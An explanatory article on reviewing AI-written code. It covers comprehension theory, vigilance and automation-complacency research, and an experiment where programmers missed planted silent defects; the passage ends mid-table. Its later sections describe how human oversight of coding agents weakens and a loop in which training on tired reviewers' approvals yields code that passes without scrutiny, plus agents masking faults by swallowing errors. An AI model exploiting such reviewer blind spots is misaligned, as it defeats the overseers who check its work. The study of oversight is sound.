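# Reviewing code written by AI systems: vigilance, comprehension and loss of focus

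## What changes when a programmer reviews code instead of writing it

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. A proposal to change shared code is called a pull request, and software teams mostly review it as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. For decades, one person wrote the change and a colleague checked it. Since the early 2020s, programmers have also been able to ask an AI model to write the code, which they then have to judge themselves.

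Reviewing code is clearly a different activity from writing it. Most of the argument is about whether reviewing a model's code also differs from reviewing a colleague's, which is much less obvious.

### Three ways of working with a model

Inline completion involves the least reviewing. As the programmer types, the tool predicts the next few words or lines and shows them in grey, and the programmer can accept them with one key. The programmer checks whether a fragment, in a file already open, matches what they meant to write seconds earlier.

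In chat, the programmer describes what they need in ordinary language, gets back a block of code and copies it into the program by hand. The block may be a whole function, and the programmer has to work out whether it fits the surrounding code, which the model may never have seen.

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a goal, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished work. The programmer now reads a diff that may span many files, along with test results and the agent's own summary, after the agent has made all the coding decisions. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the developer's remaining work as specifying intent, evaluating the agent's work, and deciding whether to accept, redirect or revise it. Some developers accept the code without examining it closely, a habit called vibe coding.

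Two large developers of these models have published figures for how much of their own code the models write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. Pichai (2026) reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of new code at Google was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 25% for October 2024. Both companies are reporting on themselves and sell the tools. Pichai also doesn't define what counts as AI-generated, so the Google figure may count a line accepted from a completion the same way as a file written by an agent.

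The share looks lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in the journal *Science* that attributed about 29% of Python functions from US programmers on GitHub to AI. The trend toward AI-written code is clear enough, but the 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for the average software team.

### How people come to understand code

Program comprehension is the process of working out what code does, how and why. Most of the theory dates from the decade after 1978, and *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) traces its history. In 1979, Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer described bottom-up reading, in which the reader recognises what a few statements do together, treats them as a single chunk, and joins chunks into bigger ones until the whole program makes sense. Ruven Brooks described top-down reading. The reader starts with a guess about what the program does, based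 on its name or on experience of similar programs, and then looks in the code for confirmation.

Programmers get this confirmation from cues that Brooks called beacons, which signal "the occurrence of certain structures or operations" (quoted in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, 2026). For instance, an experienced programmer who sees two values swapped inside a loop will infer that the code is probably sorting a list, and may never read the rest of the loop carefully. Beginners get less from such cues. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) found that experienced programmers concentrated on the important areas of a program, while novices hardly discriminated between areas.

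Programmers mix top-down and bottom-up reading. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) summarises the research as showing that developers switch between them according to task and context, and that top-down reading is more efficient. Programmers also tend to read small snippets line by line and rely more on expectations and cues for larger pieces, according to the literature that White, Rose and colleagues (2026) review in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*. Koenemann and Robertson (1991) watched expert programmers modify a complex program and found that they read only the parts they judged relevant. The experts read bottom-up only when code directly concerned them or when their guesses failed.

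Reading code only as needed is a sensible use of limited attention, but it can leave a programmer with a weaker understanding of the program. Wyrich describes an experiment by Littman and colleagues in which some programmers traced the flow of data through the whole program and others read only as needed. The systematic readers formed a better mental model, meaning a picture of how the program behaves that lets a person predict what a change will do, and they were more successful at the modification the researchers had set. Wyrich also recounts David Gilmore's argument that people detect bugs while they are still working out what the code does, rather than by comparing it with a finished understanding. If Gilmore is right, a reviewer who very quickly decides what the code is also shortens the stage at which people notice errors.

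The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part handles in the world and why it is the way it is. That programmer can also see which existing feature a new request resembles and build on it. Naur held that no documentation can convey this last ability, because nobody can write down rules for recognizing such resemblances.

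His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the annotated program text, full documentation and written design discussion, but in several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and offered simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

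The compiler story is an anecdote, and Naur's paper has only one other. That is too little evidence for his conclusion that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and a few lines later he calls the attempt "at best costly". But the story is relevant here because group A were reviewing other people's changes, and they caught the bad ones because they had the program's theory and the people making the changes did not. A programmer who built a system by hand and now asks an agent to extend it is in the same good position as group A. After approving a few hundred of the agent's changes with little scrutiny, that programmer is closer to the position of the people who inherited the compiler. Chou and colleagues call this gradual loss of understanding cognitive debt.

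Memory research gives another reason to expect authors to know more about their code than reviewers do. People remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named this the generation effect in 1978, after experiments in which some participants supplied the second word of a pair from a cue and its first letter, while others read both words. The effect makes it likely that authors remember more of their code than reviewers do, although a reviewer who predicts what each line will do before reading on is also generating something. Experiments with word pairs can't show how large the difference is for software.

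### A payment charged twice

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that tries a payment again when it fails. The model returns this:

```python
def charge_with_retry(client, customer_id, amount, attempts=3):
    for attempt in range(attempts):
        try:
            return client.charge(customer_id, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed(customer_id)
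```

The function sends a payment service a request to charge the customer. If the request times out, the function waits and tries again, with a longer wait after each attempt, and stops after three attempts. The names are accurate, and the growing delay is standard good practice. The accompanying test passes. It uses a stand-in for the payment service that times out once and then succeeds, and it checks that the function returns a successful payment.

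Suppose the first request reaches the payment service, which takes the money and sends a reply, but the network loses the reply. The function can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived, so it sends the request again and the customer pays twice. If the network loses all three replies, the customer pays three times and then gets a message that the payment failed.

This is a silent defect, an error in code that runs and passes the available checks. The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program attaches to the payment so that the service can recognise a repeat and avoid charging again. The program has to create the key once, before the loop. If it creates a new key on each pass, the double charge returns. The correct and faulty versions differ only in the position of one line.

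| What an author would have had to decide | What the diff shows | What the reviewer must reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| What a timeout means | The code catches it and tries again | A timeout leaves the outcome unknown, and the money may already have moved |
| Whether repeating the request is safe | A second call identical to the first | Whether this payment service recognises repeats, a fact that lives in its documentation |
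| What to tell the customer at the end | A "payment failed" error | The customer may have paid, and may now press the button again |
| Which failures the test should imitate | A passing test | The stand-in loses the request; no test loses the reply |

A human author might have got every one of these wrong, but typing the line that catches the timeout would at least have given them an occasion to wonder what a timeout is. A reviewer has to raise such questions unprompted, because everything in the right-hand column concerns something missing from the diff. The code that is there reads well, and its beacons (the name, the loop and the growing delay) correctly identify it as a retry.

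The function also needlessly waits four seconds after the third failure before giving up, which is easy to spot. A reviewer who points out only this delay has made a correct and useful comment but has missed the double charge.

### The case that this is ordinary code review

Reading code is different from writing it, and White and colleagues cite brain-imaging research that found distinct profiles for the two. But programmers were reviewing code long before AI arrived, so it is fair to ask what has changed for reviewers.

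Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2012 for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing among 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Comments on style, readability and unused code were twice as common. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

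Interviewees then also named understanding the code as their main challenge, and 91% of the surveyed programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. So reviewers who half-understand a change, comment on something superficial and approve it are not a new problem created by AI. The payment bug isn't new either. Programs were charging customers twice before language models existed, which is why payment services offer idempotency keys.

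A sceptic could argue that a model's code is in one respect easier to review. A tester told Bacchelli and Bird that a reviewer's biggest information need was "what instigated the change", and the programmer who requested the code already knows that. The programmer can also question an agent at any hour and ask it to rewrite everything without worrying about causing offence. Programmers who maintain software after its makers have left the company already work with code that has no author to consult. On quality, Anthropic reports that many of its staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly on a par by mid-2026. This is a developer's account of its own product, but if it is roughly right, the code under review is no worse than when people wrote it.

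There is a strong case against calling the review of AI code a new mental task. Programmers' reviews of human-written code were already hurried and shallow, and they missed a lot. Anyone who calls the task new has to show how it differs from that kind of reviewing.

### What might make it different

The best-documented change is that there is more code to review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by 25% or more since their teams adopted AI tools, and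 45% named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that lines of code overstate the gain, but it also calls human review a new bottleneck.

However, having more code to review would make reviewing a different kind of task only if it changed how people read, for instance from tracing the code to glancing at its beacons. The extra comments and revisions in Chen and Stratton's data are some evidence against the idea that reviewers have simply given up.

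The other proposed differences concern the code and whoever stands behind it. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, gives the most compact version. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, a post from May, starts from what he calls a control gate. A programmer who does not understand a system cannot get far in changing it by hand, so the work itself tests understanding. When an agent's change has already passed the automated tests, nothing tests whether the reviewer understands it. The reviewer has to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis offers four reasons why they will judge it badly:

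1. The Dunning-Kruger effect: people with little competence in a task tend to overrate themselves at it, because judging the work takes the same skill as doing it. He concludes that junior programmers are at greater risk.
2. The illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand mechanisms far better than they do. In the original study, students overrated their grasp of how things like sewing machines and can openers work.
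3. Plausibility: a model generates the most probable continuation, so its faulty code looks right. Human errors come from slips, overload or muddled plans, and another person can often catch them by thinking differently.
4. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence.

The first two points are about people, and they apply equally to someone reviewing a colleague's code. Spinellis's point is that programmers have to understand something in order to produce code. That requirement never applied to reviewers, but it meant that at least one person had been forced to understand something before a colleague's change reached review. When an agent writes the change, there may be no such person. This is a better argument than the Dunning-Kruger effect, from which I can't derive the same conclusion.

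Human and AI authors do differ in the way Spinellis's plausibility argument describes, though he asserts the difference and does not measure it. His account of models is also incomplete, since developers now train them further by rewarding code that passes tests. If anything, this strengthens his worry, because the errors that survive such training should be in behavior the tests do not cover. The theory of beacons supplies a mechanism he leaves out. A confused human author often leaves traces of the confusion, such as a vague name or an abandoned comment, and reviewers learn to slow down there. A model can produce conventional names and tidy loops whether or not the underlying logic is sound. On this account, experienced reviewers are also at risk, because they rely on beacons the most.

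When an AI system writes the code, the reviewer also has no human author to consult. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees went to talk to the author in person in 20% to 40% of reviews, and the author could recall why a line was there. An agent can explain the payment function too, and within the same session it may still have a record of the steps it took. In a new session it has only the code and whatever notes the project keeps. It will produce a fluent reason with or without that record. Reviewers also know which of their colleagues are careful and which have never worked on payments. A model's reliability is harder to learn because it varies from task to task, and the next version may behave differently.

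Finally, the requester and the reviewer are often the same person. The sceptic is right that this helps the reviewer know the purpose of a change, but it also makes it harder to find what the request left out. A programmer who never thought about lost replies will not mention them to the model and will probably not look for them in the diff, whereas a colleague might have thought of them. Some organisations have removed even this reviewer from part of the process. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.

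### Telling the two views apart

Field data on firms that adopt agents cannot show whether reviewing AI-written code differs from reviewing human-written code, because adoption changes the amount of code, its origin and the reviewer's role all at once. An experiment could separate these factors by giving programmers diffs of equal length, from equally unfamiliar projects, with the same kinds of silent defect, some written by people and some by models. The experimenters would tell half the reviewers the truth about who wrote each diff and tell the other half the reverse. If origin makes no difference to reviewing, detection rates should match across all four combinations of true and stated origin. A difference by true origin would suggest that surface features of the code affect detection, while a difference by stated origin would suggest that trust in machines does.

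The experiment could also have some participants write the request themselves and then review the result, while others review the same diff without having written the request. If the requesters miss more of what the request left out, their double role is the cause. A second addition would be to increase the number of diffs per hour for both human-written and model-written code. If detection falls equally for both, the problem is workload, and any team of very fast programmers would cause it too.

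Wyrich notes that common measures of code comprehension mostly fail to correlate with one another, so a quiz score alone would prove little. Testing whether the reviewer catches the double charge, and whether they can repair it a week later without creating the key inside the loop, would give much stronger evidence.

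## What research on monitoring machines predicts

Programmers who approve an agent's changes mostly see code that works and have to notice the occasional change that doesn't. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War, first with radar screens and later with control rooms and autopilots. Their best-known finding, that attention fades within about half an hour, probably applies least to code review. Their findings on rare errors and on trust in machines that are usually right matter more.

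### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second, and participants had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about once every hundred movements. Some participants watched for two hours, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

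Performance dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports an early drop of about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The vigilance decrement is this tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches for them. Performance recovered fully after a rest. A telephone message after an hour, urging the participant to try harder, also helped a lot. Warning participants to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference.

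Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Code reviewers rarely get such feedback. When they miss a defect, the change looks the same to them as a sound one, at least until something breaks.

Psychologists still disagree about why vigilance declines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main explanations. One is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. In support of this, several experiments found steeper declines on more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. The rival explanation is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. In support of that, people have done worse on an undemanding task than when they had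 two tasks at once, and they report more stray thoughts as a session goes on.

If reviewers lose focus because their attention runs out, a review tool should make each review easier, but if they lose focus because they are bored, it should give them more to do. One experiment found that performance did not decline over time when the task was moderately difficult, which would reconcile the two explanations, but the result has not always replicated.

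Other theories hold that the supply of attention stays constant but people direct it elsewhere. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually weigh the value of carrying on with a task against whatever else they could be doing, mostly without being aware of it. This could apply to a programmer with a second agent waiting in another window, though the theory is based on much simpler tasks.

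The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters produce the vigilance decrement themselves, by forcing people to keep a watch nobody would choose to keep. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in automated driving and military surveillance. As in the experiments, people doing those jobs can't decide when the next event comes.

### Seeing less, or objecting less

A reviewer who reports fewer defects may have become worse at telling good code from bad, or more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities. It assumes that every change arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that defective changes arouse more on average than sound ones, though the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer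 objects. A higher criterion means fewer false alarms but more missed defects.

If H is the share of defective changes the reviewer flags, and F is the share of sound changes flagged by mistake, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. To take invented figures, a reviewer who flags 70% of defective changes and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.8. A reviewer who flags 40% and 2% also has a d′ of about 1.8. The second reviewer catches far fewer defects but is just as good at telling the two kinds of change apart. A manager who counted only the defects found would conclude that this reviewer had lost skill.

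Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a long watch. As *The vigilance decrement* recounts, John Swets concluded in 1977 that the criterion consistently becomes stricter and that a loss of sensitivity is fairly unlikely. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them.

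A third possibility raised in the review is that people have stopped looking. They would then produce neither hits nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A code reviewer who scrolls to the approve button without reading would produce the same pattern.

### When defects become rare

The best criterion depends on how common defects are. If p is the share of changes that are defective, and correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective change as from a sound one, where

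β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 4 when 20% of changes are defective and 49 when 2% are. Assuming normal curves, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 who used the best possible criterion would catch 55% of defects in the first case and 10% in the second. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the figures become 92% and 51%. Even a tireless reviewer who weighed the two errors perfectly would catch a smaller share of defects as the code improved, so a falling catch rate is weak evidence of laziness.

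People are more likely to report a signal when signals are common. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed participants rows of six disks and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. They varied the proportion of such rows from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose with it. People searching images for targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, likewise miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect.

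Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, explain the effect with a two-part model. When targets are rare, searchers need more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching each image sooner. Their underlying sensitivity stays the same. Early stopping may be the bigger problem for code, because a reviewer who stops after two of nine files will miss any problems in the other seven.

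The following numbers are invented, but they show what rarity does to a reviewer's job:

| | Error-prone model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defective changes | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of defects caught | 70% | 40% |
| Defects found | 140 | 8 |
| Defects missed | 60 | 12 |
| Changes read per defect found | about 7 | 125 |

The reviewer now catches a much smaller share of the defects, but only 12 escape instead of 60. If the catch rate had stayed at 70%, 6 would have escaped. The team is still better off with the better model, even though the reviewer is less careful, at least if the defects are equally serious.

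At ten changes a day, the reviewer used to find at least one defect on most days and now finds one every two and a half weeks. They see only the 8 defects they caught, which suggests a defect rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%. If they set their criterion by the lower rate, they will make it too strict and miss even more defects.

Habits may slow this down. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in several studies, people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, no matter how frequent signals were in the later test. If the same is true of programmers, those who learned to review code from error-prone models should check code from better models more carefully than newcomers do.

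Whether the reading is worth the time is a question of cost. Reviewing a change pays when

defect rate × catch rate × loss avoided per defect caught > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs $50 of a programmer's time. Reviewing the error-prone model's code is worth the money if catching a defect saves more than about $357, while for the better model the saving has to exceed $6,250. Many defects in payment code would cost more than that, but hardly any in a script run only once would. This calculation leaves out false alarms and what the reviewer learns about the system, and that knowledge might justify some reviews that find nothing.

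The same reasoning applies to each extra minute within a review, which is worth spending if the additional defects it is likely to catch would do enough harm to justify the time. When defects are rarer, it makes sense to stop sooner, so some of the early stopping in the low-prevalence effect is reasonable. It becomes a mistake when a reviewer looks as briefly at a change where a missed defect would do serious harm as at one where it would do little.

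### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants watched a pointer, so his clock experiments couldn't show the problems that arise when an agent does skilled work that the reviewer used to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described these problems for chemical plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to check the machine and do whatever the designers couldn't automate.

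Bainbridge's central irony is that operators need more skill than usual when they take over after something goes wrong, but have had less practice because they have only been monitoring. People also retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, and that the next generation would have no way to acquire their skills. Reviewing AI-written code may similarly depend on programmers who learned to write code before agents existed.

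In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators need time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A programmer who opens a diff from an agent that has been working alone for an hour starts without that picture.

Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" when the computer makes decisions faster and using more information than a person can. The person can't check in real time whether each decision follows the rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent can similarly hide a fault by writing code that catches an error and returns a default value without reporting it.

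Bainbridge's 1983 paper reports no experiment of its own. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) supplied some evidence. Participants in a flight simulation handled tracking and fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults and sometimes missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others, and those with the constant system detected fewer of its failures. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

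This reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right is called automation complacency. In the experiment, it depended on people having other work to do, which suggests that a programmer may do fine when reviewing one diff and nothing else, but miss things when supervising three agents. The experiment also suggests that an erratic model could keep its reviewers more alert than a consistent one, provided they can see that it is erratic.

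Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, overlaps with complacency. It leads people to make errors of commission, when they act on a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives accepting a duplicated routine as an example of a commission error and overlooking a missing test as an example of an omission error.

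Reviewers are likely to make omission errors when tests pass, because it is easy to treat a passing test like an alarm that hasn't gone off. The payment function in the earlier example passed its test but could still charge a customer twice. To catch that bug, the reviewer has to think of a case nobody tested, which is harder than disagreeing with a line on the screen.

Experience offers limited protection against complacency and automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Telling senior programmers to be careful is therefore unlikely to improve their reviews of AI-written code much.

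In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, an expert system helped participants with a navigation task and then stopped working. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions understood the situation better, and those with a weaker understanding took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of understanding mainly to the shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A programmer in the same position would have a poorer mental model of the system, which would show up when somebody has to repair what an agent's change broke.

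### From watching machines to reading code

Mackworth's pointer moved every second whether or not anyone was paying attention, and observers could not go back to a skip they had missed. A code reviewer can reread a diff, run it, or return to it later. That control matters because Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better on vigilance tasks when they set the pace. For finished changes, at least, it also makes the check that Bainbridge considered impossible feasible, though slow and laborious.

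Breast cancer screening provides the best test of what happens when experts set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, which 360 specialists had examined during their normal work. Screening detected cancer in 0.82% of the women, so the specialists were looking for something rare, and mistakes could have serious consequences. They chose when to take breaks and typically spent 36 seconds on each woman's images.

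The share of cancers that specialists detected did not fall over as many as 200 breast screening cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The specialists sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per case at the start to 55 by the 200th, and recalled fewer women for further tests, 3.24% instead of 4.66%. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms. In part of the data, two specialists had read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, which rules out the explanation that the harder cases came earlier.

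A Norwegian study of 610,104 women is less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists' cancer detections fell by about 5%, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that both groups became more reluctant to recall women, and that this reduced detections more in Norway. Even so, a 5% fall is far from a collapse in attention after half an hour, so Mackworth's experiments are the wrong evidence for limiting code review to 30 minutes.

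Mammography is a visual task, and specialists can sometimes tell from a quarter-second glance that an image contains something abnormal. A reviewer couldn't spot a missing idempotency key that way, because code review requires reasoning, often about things that aren't in the diff. Older research on complex tasks has produced conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment with three displays in which detection declined from the first signal. In other experiments it describes, with 6 to 36 sources to watch, people showed little or no decline over several hours but missed many signals throughout. How attention changes during code review therefore needs to be measured directly.

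The prediction about rare defects is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who sets the pace. Anyone judging uncertain evidence should demand more of it before reporting a defect when defects are rarer, unless missing one does correspondingly more harm. The English results don't contradict this, since cancer was rare throughout the study and there was no comparison in which it was common. We don't yet know how much more evidence programmers actually demand when defects are rarer, or whether they demand too much.

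Complacency is harder to predict. A self-paced reviewer can slow down for a difficult change but can also hurry through all of them, and the specialists' extra speed was harmless partly because they knew where to look. Studies that plant defects in code, such as the silent-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, can test whether programmers speed up as safely.

### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

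*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that people who delegate work to agents get less practice at the thinking that oversight requires. They also have to approve a stream of requests and read more intermediate output than they can absorb, so they start to rely on shortcuts. Over time they become less able to notice or correct a bad action.

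The evidence that developers take shortcuts when overseeing agents is much stronger than the evidence that their skills degrade. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. The study shows how developers oversee agents, but not that they used to do it better. The evidence for lasting harm comes from research on skill loss with other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help differs from overseeing an agent. Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research on degradation in different settings.

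The slogan also combines two claims. One is that people lose programming skill when they stop programming, which is plausible and close to what Bainbridge said. The other is that overseeing makes people worse at overseeing, but reviewers get practice by reviewing, just as radiologists learn to judge mammograms by judging them. The argument therefore depends on how much good reviewing requires skills that people keep only by writing code. Naur's account of programming gives some reason to think it requires them heavily, but that account is also a theory.

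Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which means following a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reply for someone approving commands while an agent runs, but it is weaker for someone reading a finished diff, because that person is evaluating a returned result, as a search engine user does.

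The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve changes that look convincing, AI developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and further training produces output that is even easier to approve without thinking. The loop is plausible wherever approvals are used in training, and it would make silent defects harder to find, but the paper gives no measured case of it in code review.

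## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the defects

When researchers plant silent defects in AI-written code, programmers miss many of them and often feel confident about the result. Most of these programmers check the code, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect. We don't know whether they would do better with a colleague's code, because there appears to be no fair experiment comparing the two.

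### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them with. Six participants rated their Python as beginner, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each task's brief listed every requirement, and the agent wrote its code straight into the participant's file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

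Before submitting a solution, participants had to get it past an automatic check whose contents they couldn't see. The experimenters told them it covered only basic functionality, so passing did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, visibly broken on another and silently defective on the third, in an order that varied between participants. The silently defective code passed the check, but the visibly broken code failed it, and a comment explained the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

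Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable silent-defect cases, or 39%. They had also rated, out of five, their confidence that each solution met all the requirements, and the rating was 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for fixed ones, at 4.12 against 4.30 in the first round and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second.

This is a problem for teams that rely on reviewers to ask for help when they feel unsure. If participants had asked a colleague for help whenever their confidence was below 4, they would have done so for only 9 of the 43 misses.

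Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a somewhat better guide. The ratings averaged 4.14 out of five when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But a rating was informative only relative to that person's usual rating. People who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than people who didn't.

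### Generic checks and targeted checks

In one of the tasks, the agent had to add up what each member of a gym-like business owed. Approved charges count towards the total, cancelled charges don't, and refunds reduce it. The defective code ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. With invented amounts, the code behaves like this:

| What the participant tries | Correct total | Defective code's total |
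|---|---|---|
| A $50 approved charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 approved charge and a $20 cancelled charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 approved charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

A generic check, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to check its work, doesn't look for any particular error and could easily miss this one. A targeted check starts from a specific risk in the requirements. The cancelled charge in the second row is a targeted check, but for the wrong risk. Only the check in the third row exposes the defect, although a participant could also find it by reading the code.

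Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases. In 65, participants did something beyond the compulsory check. In 40 they made a targeted check, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, in 30 they recognised the defect from that evidence, and in 26 they then fixed the code. The other two fixes did not follow this sequence. The paper's text attributes both to reading and editing the code by hand, but a figure caption attributes one of them to a generic check.

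| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missed: only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Missed: generic checks only | 23 |
| Missed: a targeted check of the wrong risk | 5 |
| Missed: revealing evidence, misread | 5 |
| Recognised but not fixed | 4 |
| Fixed after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed by another route | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never made a targeted check. They fixed the defect 65% of the time when they made one, compared with 6% when they didn't. The hardest step was working out what to test. After that, participants got through each later stage about 87% of the time.

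Interviews after the session suggest how this happened. One participant ran the test cases and the automatic check, saw both pass, and assumed the solution was correct. Another asked the agent to generate tests and then ran them, which left the agent to choose what to test. A third noticed that the supplied example didn't include the same word in both capitals and lower case, tested that case, and found the defect.

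Five participants had evidence that revealed the defect but didn't understand what it meant. This is like seeing a $50 balance for a member who had got all their money back, and moving on. A better test suite would not have helped them unless it also stated the right answer.

Generic and targeted checks are not always easy to tell apart. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code, and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The researchers also knew where each defect was, which made it easier to see which risks mattered.

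The briefs listed the requirements, which made the job easier than much real reviewing. A participant could read the requirement about refunds and test it. In the earlier payment example, nobody had written down what should happen when the network loses a reply, so a reviewer would have had to think of that requirement before testing it.

### How much depends on the defect

The 39% average hides large differences between tasks:

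| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
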